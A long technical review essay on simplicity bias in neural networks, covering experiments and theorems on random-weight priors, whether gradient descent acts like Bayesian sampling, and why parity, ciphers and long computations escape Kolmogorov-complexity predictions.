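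A random network is far more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one, but there are far more complex functions. By Zipf's law, the functions ranked from a thousand to two thousand have about the same total probability as those ranked from a million to two million. Random networks will therefore often compute complex functions, and their bias towards simplicity doesn't mean that most of them compute simple ones.

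### Changing the strength of the bias

The first experiment did not show whether the bias explains why networks learn well, because the researchers could not change the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues found a way to do this using the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs.

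The 2018 network used ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, which squeeze every number into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights are small, tanh barely distorts the signal, and two similar inputs remain similar through the layers. When the weights are large, the units saturate near −1 or 1, and a small difference between two inputs can grow with each layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. Physicists call the first regime ordered and the second chaotic.

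The spread of the random weights (their standard deviation, after scaling) determines the regime. The researchers varied it from 1 to 8 in networks with ten layers of 40 units, again with seven inputs, and drew 100 million settings of the weights. At a spread of 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network, and the simplicity bias weakened as the spread increased. The spread hardly matters in a ReLU network, partly because doubling every weight in one without constant terms scales the output without changing its sign.

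Even the chaotic networks were strongly biased toward simple functions by ordinary standards. The researchers estimate that at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10^-39, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10^-14, or one in 30 trillion. At a spread of 1, random networks produced functions of low, medium and high complexity about equally often, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K and the probability of each one shrinks at about the same rate.

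Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes the difference between the ordered and chaotic regimes as one of slope. P(f) falls as 2^(−aK), with a = 1 in the ordered regime and a < 1 in the chaotic regime. A calculation shows why a modest change in slope matters so much. Suppose that 2^K functions exist at each complexity K up to 128, that the function to be learned has complexity 20, and that training supplies 64 of the 128 rows of its table. Suppose also that each wrong function matches those 64 rows by chance with probability 2^(−64).

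With a slope of 1, the target has a weight of 2^-20. At each level of complexity K, the wrong functions that fit have a combined weight of 2^K × 2^-64 × 2^-K, which is 2^-64. Over all 128 levels that comes to 2^-57, far less than the target's weight. With a slope of one half, the target's weight is 2^-10, but the wrong functions of complexity 128 that fit have a combined weight of 2^128 × 2^-64 × 2^-64, which is 1, about a thousand times the target's. A learner with this prior would almost always choose a complicated wrong answer. Even the steeper prior fails when the target is very complex. A target of complexity 100 has a weight of 2^-100 at slope 1, far below the 2^-57 of the wrong functions.

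Trained networks followed this pattern. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 rows of a 128-row table until they made no errors on those rows, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given set of 64 rows, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, networks whose starting weights had a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. Networks with a spread of 1 usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 usually settled on a more complex one. In a related experiment with 100 training rows, the researchers took 10,000 samples of each kind and found that their complexities barely overlapped. Solutions had a complexity of at most about 70 at a spread of 1 and at least about 70 at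 a spread of 8.

Changing the initial spread also changes how gradient descent moves through weight space, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the prior. Still, intervening on the bias gives better evidence than the earlier correlation, and the result makes it hard to argue that the prior at random weights is irrelevant to what networks learn. Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks by combining the prior with an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity were to fit the training data, a comparison that belongs to step 3.

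The benefit of simplicity bias depends on the data. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, the physicist Ard Louis, a co-author of both experiments, points out that these networks do no better than random guessing on average across all Boolean functions. They succeed on real problems because real data tend to be simple in a way that suits them.

### Depth, architecture and larger networks

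Adding layers to a network can strengthen or weaken its simplicity bias. If step 2 followed from the nature of neural networks, the bias would survive most changes of design. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared ReLU networks with zero, one, two, five and eight hidden layers, drawing a million random parameter settings for each. Going from zero to two layers increased the number of complex functions, probably because the shallowest networks cannot express many of them. Beyond two, extra layers shifted the distribution towards simpler functions. In tanh networks with large weights, extra layers have the opposite effect, because each one amplifies the differences between inputs. Mingard's thesis includes a proof that in the limit of infinite depth, a chaotic tanh network has a uniform prior, which gives every function the same probability and therefore has no simplicity bias.

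*Neural Redshift* (2024) generalises the point. It proposes that a network favours functions of a particular level of complexity, that the architecture determines this level, and that researchers can observe it in networks with random weights. On this view, only certain designs favour low complexity. The designs in common use plausibly do so because engineers keep what works, and the chaotic networks learned simple targets badly. That makes step 2 more credible for popular architectures than for networks in general, but anyone applying it to a new architecture needs to measure the bias again.

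Evidence about transformers, the architecture behind current language models, agrees with the evidence from small networks. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Bhattamishra, Patel, Kanade and Blunsom on transformers and Boolean functions as finding a similar bias with other measures of complexity. Goldblum and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, report that even language models with random weights tend to generate low-complexity sequences. That result concerns the text a network produces when sampled, not how often random weights compute a given function. A network could generate repetitive text even if the function it computes from prompts to responses were complicated.

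Researchers cannot count functions directly in larger networks, because hardly any would appear twice. They can instead look at how a network labels a limited set of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network of four convolutional layers and 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. They drew 250 random settings of the weights and estimated the probability of each resulting set of labels with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of random networks with infinitely wide layers. More probable labellings were simpler as measured by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images whose label would change if the image were changed slightly.

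They also estimated the probability that random weights would reproduce the correct labels of 10,000 training images, then replaced a growing share of those labels with random ones. The probability fell by many orders of magnitude as that share grew. If the Gaussian approximation is sound, regular labellings are therefore much more probable than irregular ones at a realistic size. The approximation agreed very well with direct counting on ten images of handwritten digits, the largest such test the researchers report.

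Mingard and colleagues extended their experiment to images, training networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. As before, networks with larger initial weights or more layers made more errors on new images, and networks with larger random weights produced more complex labellings. The system was too big for the full calculation they had done with seven inputs, so they argue from the similarity between the two sets of results.

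Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They started from the trained weights, moved away in random directions, and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region in which the model behaves almost identically. They estimated the chance that random initial weights would fall inside this region at about one in 10^360,000,000.

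That chance is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, whereas storing all 31 million weights at 32 bits each would take only about 1 billion, and a cleverer description might take far less. The region surrounds only one setting of the weights, and settings elsewhere may behave the same way. If none did, the function would be far rarer than its description length suggests. The basic method also tends to underestimate volumes, though Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with a correction. Their figure is therefore best treated as a rough lower limit on P(f), and it doesn't establish whether P(f) is close to 2^-K(f) for a language model.

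Comparisons between regions are probably more informative than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose found that the regions around networks that overfitted their training data were smaller than those around networks that generalised well. This fits the idea that simpler behaviour takes up more of weight space, but does not require Kolmogorov complexity to be the relevant measure of simplicity.

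### Lempel-Ziv complexity and "the" universal prior

Sterkenburg's objection builds on the first section's point that every prior favours simplicity in a trivial sense, because one can always design a code that gives more probable hypotheses shorter codewords. Sterkenburg accepts that it is "interesting and possibly significant" that the prior of certain networks resembles that of a popular compression algorithm and also suits real-world data. But Sterkenburg rejects the further suggestion that this prior is a proxy for "the" universal prior and so draws some support from the theory of optimal prediction. The measured bias is one particular inductive bias, and the useful next question is which kinds of data it suits.

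Although every prior has some code that fits it, the experiments tested a substantive claim, that random ReLU networks favour tables that a Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses well. The researchers took Lempel-Ziv complexity from earlier work on other systems and did not tailor it to the network, so the prediction could have failed. It did fail for the random matrix map, and the slope changed in chaotic networks.

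The inference from that claim to one about Kolmogorov complexity is much weaker, in large part because the tables are so small. Any 128-bit table has a program that lists its bits, so the complexities of two tables on the same machine can't differ by much more than 128 bits. Changing the machine can alter a description length by far more than that, so Kolmogorov complexity can't rank these tables unless the machine is specified. The experiments rank them by their complexity under a particular compressor.

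Lempel-Ziv complexity also misses some kinds of regularity. The binary digits of π have high Lempel-Ziv complexity although a short program generates them, and Dingle and colleagues exclude maps that mainly produce outputs of this kind. If a random network almost never computed a function whose table came from the digits of π, that would fit both a bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity and the upper bound in terms of K, which permits simple functions to be rare. It would count against only the full two-sided claim in step 2, and these experiments were not designed to look for missing simple functions. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats such functions as a sign of simplicity bias in ordinary maps, and adds that researchers still do not fully understand which systems show the bias.

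The experimenters are more careful than some of those who cite them. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote only that "it may be" that networks approximate universal induction, and that making the connection rigorous would need more theoretical work. They also noted that their argument from the bound predicts what form a map's bias will take if it has one, but does not prove that the map is biased. Mingard and colleagues say that there "may be fruitful links" with Solomonoff induction. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds to the one present at random weights. Louis considers the simplicity bias too broad to explain why one architecture does better than another on particular data.

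Mingard's thesis gives a more theoretical reason for comparing networks to Solomonoff induction. It argues that the priors of many architectures follow Zipf's law, that Solomonoff's prior does too in the limit, and that a prior must have this form for efficient learning. If so, networks and universal machines share an important property, the rate at which probability falls from the most probable function to the least. But two priors can share this rate and still rank the functions differently, and a prediction about a network's goals depends on the ranking.

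The evidence therefore supports a modest version of step 2. Random weights in several standard designs favour functions with highly compressible outputs, strongly enough to offset the far greater number of irregular functions. This explains much of why a network trained on regular data doesn't simply memorise it. The differences in complexity are large, often dozens of bits on a scale of 128, and several measures agree about them. The evidence is less useful for comparing two goals when one is supposed to be only slightly simpler, because the measures could disagree about which is simpler, and either goal's probability could be far below the ceiling set by its complexity.

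Many of the systems that alignment researchers worry about also acquire their final behaviour through further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of text. This training starts from a particular set of learned weights, so the map from weight changes to new behaviour takes a great many bits to describe. Like the random matrix, it violates the condition that the map be simple. The coding argument still gives a bound, but the bound now depends on how complex a behaviour is given the learned weights. A behaviour that would be improbable in a fresh network could be common near those weights, and we can't identify such behaviours by counting 128-bit tables at random initialisation.

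## Whether gradient descent preserves the bias of random weights

Step 3 is the claim that gradient descent fits the training data without changing the relative frequencies that functions have at random weights. To test it, researchers compare two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. The first comes from drawing random weights repeatedly and discarding every network that makes an error on S. The chance that a surviving network computes f is

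P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit S. The B stands for Bayes, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a learner whose prior is P(f). The second probability, P_SGD(f|S), is the chance that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights. If the two are close for every f, SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler and step 3 is true.

Suppose only two functions fit the training data, and random weights compute the first with probability one in a million and the second with probability one in a billion. Then P_B is about 0.999 for the first and 0.001 for the second. P_B depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so Scherlis and Belrose's estimate that random weights would almost never reproduce Pythia 31M doesn't count against step 3. A test of step 3 would have to compare that network's region of weight space with the regions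 of other networks that fit the same text.

Many of the experiments test a weaker claim, the volume hypothesis, that most of the weights (by volume) that fit the training data also do well on new data. This could be true even if SGD and random sampling favoured different functions, because two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. A large difference in accuracy between the two methods refutes step 3 for the case tested, but equal accuracy doesn't establish it.

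### Volume and reachability

The simplest reason to expect gradient descent to preserve the bias of random weights is that regions of weight space differ enormously in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, explain that a minimum of the error that is twice as flat along each of N weights occupies 2^N times the volume, which is a factor of about 10^301 for 1,000 weights. Gradient descent doesn't pick points at random, but from a random starting point it seems far more likely to reach a huge region than a tiny one.

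The basin of attraction of a function f is the set of starting weights from which training ends at f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that the size of this basin should roughly follow the volume of weights that compute f, provided these volumes differ between functions by enough orders of magnitude to outweigh everything else that affects training. They point to a parallel in biology, where evolution finds RNA structures about as often as random genetic sequences produce them. They call the argument heuristic and don't expect it to hold for every kind of learner.

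The argument weakens as the differences in volume shrink. If one function has 10^300 times the volume of another, a search that is biased towards the second by a factor of a million will still almost always find the first. If the first has only ten times the volume, the same search will almost always find the second.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a more formal argument. If gradient descent has a suitable amount of random noise, constant over time and equally strong in every direction, the weights eventually spend time in each region of weight space in proportion to its Bayesian probability. SGD has noise of its own because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. But Scherlis and Belrose note that this noise is stronger in steep directions, and that even with ideal noise, reaching those proportions would take unrealistically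 long.

Scherlis and Belrose also show that plain gradient descent doesn't match Bayesian sampling within a single basin. Suppose the error near a minimum is ½hx² along each direction, with h = 10 in a steep direction and h = 0.1 in a shallow one, and the starting weights have a spread of 1 in both. After one unit of training time, the spread is about 0.00005 in the steep direction and 0.9 in the shallow one. Bayesian sampling would give spreads of about 0.3 and 0.95. They therefore think the strict Bayesian claim is probably false for real networks. They prefer a version in which the probability that training ends in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume, however the weights are distributed inside it. That would be enough for step 3 if all the weights in a basin computed the same function.

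Hänni and Vaintrob's objection to Bushnaq's comparison of training to Solomonoff induction also applies to this weaker version. Hänni pointed out that local search can miss simple things. The wheel is a simple idea that people invented by thinking, but evolution struggles to produce wheels because it works by small changes.

Vaintrob argued that a network favours the most efficient solution only among small modifications of its current solution, so a "learning story" must connect the final algorithm to a generic starting point. The main example is parity, which has a short description but is provably hard for gradient descent to learn. Vaintrob also cited networks trained on the multiplication tables of algebraic groups. These seem to learn many small circuits, each only somewhat better than guessing, and add up their outputs. The result is more modular than the most efficient solution and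 easier to reach by small steps, since each new circuit can reduce the error a little on its own.

Bushnaq answers that a search can be local at each moment but not over long periods, because what a learner already knows changes what it tries next. For example, someone designing a car might first imagine that the wheels turn without an engine, find a design that works under that assumption, and then return to the real problem. Vaintrob accepts that a network with concepts of language and logic could solve parity by a longer route, but expects it to arrive at a different algorithm from the one with the most volume.

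Bushnaq fully conceded that SGD doesn't sample the prior correctly and called the slides a "simplified 0-th order toy story", but still defended using volume to explain why fitting a large function to data generalises at all. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the size of the correction, which experiments can measure.

### Comparing functions one by one

Mingard and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images for training and 100 for testing. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both fitted all the training images and gave the same labels to the test images. That leaves 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30.

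To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. For P_B, they took a million samples from the infinite-width Gaussian process approximation rather than drawing random weights, since almost none would fit 10,000 images.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Their two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only about 10^-30. Functions in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The researchers found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews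 and a small network on radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

This is strong evidence that the two methods favored similar functions in these cases, but the test could miss other differences between them. The researchers also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so they could estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error rates of individual images. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits will therefore produce the same functions most often. They could still differ on other images, or compute the same labels in different ways.

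The agreement also depended on clean data. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, SGD's average error rose to 13.4% and the Bayesian error to only 5.8%. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the SGD probability, so about three quarters of the time, training produced a function that never appeared in the Bayesian sample. They attribute this to the posterior's weaker bias on noisy data, which lets other factors influence training more. That explanation fits their heuristic argument, but the result means that step 3 can fail for an ordinary network on an ordinary task.

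The optimiser's settings also matter. With the optimiser Adam, average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512 images, and quadrupling the learning rate at the larger size brought it down to 2.14%. With a different measure of error, larger batches improved generalisation instead. None of these changes alters P(f), so their effects are departures from step 3. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects because they are small compared with the gap between a trained network and one that guesses.

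These discrepancies may not be small compared with the gap between two particular functions. If each probability can be off by a factor of ten, their ratio can be off by a factor of a hundred, which is between six and seven bits. Training could then produce a function less often than its rival even if random weights favour it by five bits. Even the close agreement in the main experiment therefore gives limited support to the argument that training will produce one goal rather than another because its description is a few bits shorter.

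For the seven-input Boolean networks described in the previous section, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that predictions based on the measured prior accurately matched the complexity of the functions SGD found. This comparison doesn't assume infinite width. It is good evidence that training preserves the overall strength of the bias, though it compares levels of complexity and not individual functions.

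### Training by guessing

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) isolated the role of gradient descent by training networks without it. They used "guess and check", drawing random weights until a network labelled every training example correctly. Accuracy on new examples was comparable to that of SGD, so they concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser and proposed the volume hypothesis as an explanation.

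The guess-and-check method draws exact samples from P_B, with no infinite-width approximation, but it needs about 1/P(S) attempts for each one. Coin flips would match 16 binary labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in about four billion. A network's bias can improve those odds, but the method is practical only for very small training sets.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match between SGD and guess and check came largely from a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks by each method to distinguish 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss was already low once a network classified the training images correctly,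 so SGD changed the network very little after that. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

The labels these ReLU networks assign don't depend on the scale of the weights, so P_B is the same for the large and small weights. SGD's results changed by more than 12 percentage points between the two, so P_SGD can't have been close to P_B in both cases.

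Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Making them wider improved SGD but not guess and check, which suggests that the benefit comes from the optimiser. Making them deeper harmed both, which suggests an effect of the architecture. They used at most 32 training images. With so few, the data rule out few functions, and the optimiser can have the most influence on which one is learned.

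### Experiments and theorems from 2025 and 2026

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images and ten categories. Guessing weights at random was infeasible at this scale, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It changes a few weights at a time and penalizes returning to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The penalty needed to equalize visits across combinations shows how many weight settings produce each one. To make the calculation manageable, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and the longest run took 645 hours.

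The table below gives the results for their basic network. The "random" columns give the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

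Pakman and colleagues conclude that as the training set grows, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks and architecture becomes more important. There were exceptions, such as a deeper network trained on digits, where the advantage grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The general trend would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and often found that typical low-error networks generalised as well as SGD-trained ones or better.

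Whether the gap shrinks with more data also depends on how one measures it. On the clothing images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 examples and 1.4 times as many with 600. On the digits, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2, and the difference in percentage points shrank mainly because both methods made fewer errors. These results therefore don't yet justify extrapolating to perfect agreement on large datasets. Where typical random networks do better than SGD, as in some of Yang and colleagues' cases, step 3 is inaccurate in the other direction.

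Theorems now explain why random sampling can work well. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a large ReLU network with D layers of W units, whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all settings that fit n examples. They prove that if a smaller network with width w and depth d can explain the data, the large network's error rate is probably at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, wdWD is 5,000, while the large network has more than 40,000 weights.

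The proof resembles Bushnaq's argument about unused bits. A large network can contain the small one in some of its units while many of the other weights vary freely, so each small solution corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones. A weaker guarantee holds when some of the training labels are wrong. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had earlier found the same pattern in an experiment with a spiral-shaped dataset. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that took up most of the volume had very high test accuracy.

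Madhow and Wang call their random sampler the "dumbest" optimiser. Their theorem shows that generalisation doesn't require a clever optimiser, but not that gradient descent finds the same functions as the sampler. The theorem's bound also grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed amount of data it eventually guarantees nothing as the network gets wider.

Guess and check fails in wide networks in at least one setting, matrix factorisation, where a network must reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying structure from a limited set of measurements. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for certain activation functions, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well on such problems.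 With linear units and suitably normalised weights, however, guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly. Step 3 can therefore be badly wrong for one network and much more accurate for a deeper one with the same kind of units.

### Evidence from Bayesian neural networks

Researchers have also compared SGD with Bayesian neural networks in order to improve predictions. A Bayesian neural network averages the outputs of many networks sampled from the posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that this average predicted systematically worse than a single network trained with SGD. It predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which counts the evidence more heavily than Bayes' rule allows. If SGD were drawing single networks from the ordinary posterior, an average over many draws should usually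 have predicted at least as well as one of them.

A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reported the opposite result on the same two tasks, classifying small photographs and film reviews. The ordinary posterior predicted better than both SGD and an average of 50 separately trained networks. The paper attributes the earlier result mainly to data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule. Without augmentation, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared.

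The reply removes the best reason to think that Bayesian networks generalise poorly, but it doesn't show that SGD samples from the posterior. If SGD did, an average of 50 trained networks should come close to the Bayesian average, but the Bayesian average was better. In a comment on the exchange with Bushnaq, Hänni added that a practical sampling algorithm may move from its starting point to a nearby good solution and stay there, which would make it more like SGD than like true Bayesian sampling. Its success or failure would then be weak evidence about the real posterior. Hänni was unsure whether true Bayesian networks generalise well at all, and regarded conditioning random weights on data as basically a different learning algorithm from SGD.

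### From small classifiers to pretrained language models

The function-by-function evidence for step 3 comes from small two-label classifiers trained from random weights, on data with regular patterns, until they made no errors. Many of these networks were wide enough for the Gaussian process to be a good approximation. A section of Mingard's 2025 thesis answers the question "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?" with "Depends on the neural network". The thesis argues that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, and examines how the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that their inner layers reorganise to represent useful properties of the data.

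Language models learn a great many features, and nobody can train one a million times to count the functions it learns. Scherlis and Belrose can estimate the volume around a trained network, but this gives the chance of drawing its behaviour at random, not of reaching it by training. For future work, they suggest estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given final behaviour, which would test the hypothesis almost directly. They also expect adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the steps for different weights, to partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their volume.

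The later stages of training resemble the tested cases even less. After training a language model on text, developers often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Step 3 concerns frequencies over many random starting points, but every reinforcement-learning run on a given model starts from the same pretrained weights. Two solutions with equal volume at random initialisation could be at very different distances from those weights. The learning story Vaintrob asks for would then have to explain how training could reach a solution from what the model can already do.

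Reinforcement learning also has no fixed set of labelled examples for a function to fit, because the model's own attempts determine what it learns from. Suppose two strategies would earn the same reward, but the pretrained model tries the first in 999 of 1,000 attempts and the second in only one. Training then reinforces the first strategy 999 times as often, even if the second takes up far more of weight space. Predicting which strategy the model will end up using requires knowing how it behaves at the start of reinforcement learning, and P(f) at random weights doesn't measure that.

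## Kolmogorov complexity compared with the complexity that gradient descent tracks

Some functions have very short programs, but ordinary training almost never finds them. They are exceptions to the prediction, from steps 2 and 3, that training finds functions with short programs far more often than functions that need long ones. Comparing these exceptions with the functions that networks do learn gives a better idea of which kinds of simplicity gradient descent favours.

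### Parity

A parity function takes a fixed subset of a network's input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 30 input bits, a program for any of these functions needs a few lines of code to do the counting and 30 more bits to mark which inputs are in the subset. A lookup table for the same function would have about a billion entries.

Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can also learn the choice from very few examples. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 with 30 unknowns. About 32 random examples are usually enough to determine the answer, and the algorithm then finds it almost at once.

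Gradient descent has trouble learning parity functions because any two different ones agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parity of the first two bits and the parity of the first three differ whenever the third bit is 1. If the target is the parity of all 30 bits, a network that computes the parity of 29 of them is right half the time. Its error is no lower than random guessing would give, even though it leaves out only one bit.

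Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a bound. Suppose someone draws the target at random from N functions that are all uncorrelated with one another. At any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient of the average error then varies with the choice of target by

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / N,

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. For parities on n bits, N is 2^n.

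The reason is easiest to see when training minimises squared error. The target then affects the gradient only through its correlations with the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. Each derivative is a function of the input, and a single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most its own average square. Summed over all the weights and all N possible targets, the squared correlations come to at most G², so the average total per target is at most G²/N.

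For 30-bit inputs, N is 1,073,741,824, so the gradient for a typical target differs from the average gradient by at most about G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B random examples gives a sampling error of roughly G/√B. The batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, to make the error as small as that difference. For 100-bit inputs, the difference would be at most about G/10^15, which is close to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

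Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, which is wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't remove the problem.

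The bound concerns a randomly chosen parity, so it leaves open whether gradient descent can learn a particular one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the inputs. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a fixed parity is also hard to learn for networks with one hidden layer. At random initial weights, the expected size of the gradient for a parity of k bits is at most e^(−k/9) if k is large enough relative to the size of the network.

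### Ciphers and long computations

Consider a function that encrypts its input using a cipher with a fixed, secret 128-bit key and returns the first bit of the result. A program for it consists of the cipher's code and the key, so K is at most 128 + c bits, where c covers the code. Yet if the cipher is secure, no fast algorithm without the key can predict the function's output on new inputs noticeably better than a coin flip, even after seeing a great many examples. Nobody has proved that such functions, called pseudorandom, exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

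Solomonoff's predictor would learn this function. The regret bound limits its total loss over any number of labels to about 128 + c bits. If c were 1,000, the predictor could give the correct label a probability of one half or less at most about 1,128 times, even in a sequence of a billion labels.

Training a network is a fast algorithm in the relevant sense. If steps 2 and 3 both held for a network large enough to compute the cipher, training on a few thousand labels would usually recover the function and break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, at least one of the two steps is false for such networks. Someone could keep step 2 and say that training fails to find these functions, or keep step 3 and accept that random weights favour some other kind of simplicity.

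Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program runs, whereas a network of fixed depth performs a fixed number of sequential operations for each output. Cellular automata illustrate the difference. Each has a row of cells, which are either 0 or 1, and a short rule that updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. The networks quickly learned to predict the automaton called rule 15 perfectly, and they improved slowly throughout training on rule 54. They made no progress on rule 30, although its program is about as short as theirs.

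In a separate experiment with eight updates of rule 30, a transformer learned to predict the result. The failure at 48 updates could mean that the network was too shallow to carry out the computation, or that suitable weights existed but training couldn't find them. If the number of updates keeps growing, the network must eventually be too shallow, unless the automaton has a shortcut. Yet replacing 48 with a billion makes the program only about 25 bits longer.

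Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as a more realistic example. It learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. A short program can contain the rules, the training algorithm and a seed for the random choices, and running it for thousands of processor-hours would reproduce the trained network. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, even though its weights contain megabytes of information about chess. The length of the training program is not a useful measure of how complicated AlphaZero's strategy is.

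Goals are unlikely to resemble ciphers or rule 30, so these examples don't establish that K ranks any two goals wrongly. But they do show that we can't generally infer that training will probably find a function just because a short program computes it. An argument that training will produce a particular goal therefore has to include some reason, beyond the goal's short program, to think that the goal is easy to reach.

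### How networks can learn parity

Networks can learn parities of a few bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30 inputs. In every configuration, for at least one learning rate, SGD reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the number of inputs, k is the number of relevant bits and α is a small constant.

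This is near the limit for statistical query algorithms, which learn from noisy averages over the data rather than from individual examples. They need on the order of n^k queries for k bits among n, or about 125,000 for three bits among 50. But the growth rate worsened on larger problems, so the experiments don't show that SGD stays near the limit as n increases.

Barak and colleagues show that the gradient slightly favours the relevant inputs from the start, and that SGD gradually amplifies this advantage while the error is still near chance. The error stays there for a long time and then falls suddenly, which makes it look as if SGD searches at random. They reject that explanation because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of their million repeated runs did.

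The share of weight space that a parity function occupies doesn't explain the success either. The chance that a network with random weights even correlates noticeably with a parity of a few bits shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. SGD finds these functions because the gradient leads to them, so training can reach a function much more easily than its share of weight space suggests.

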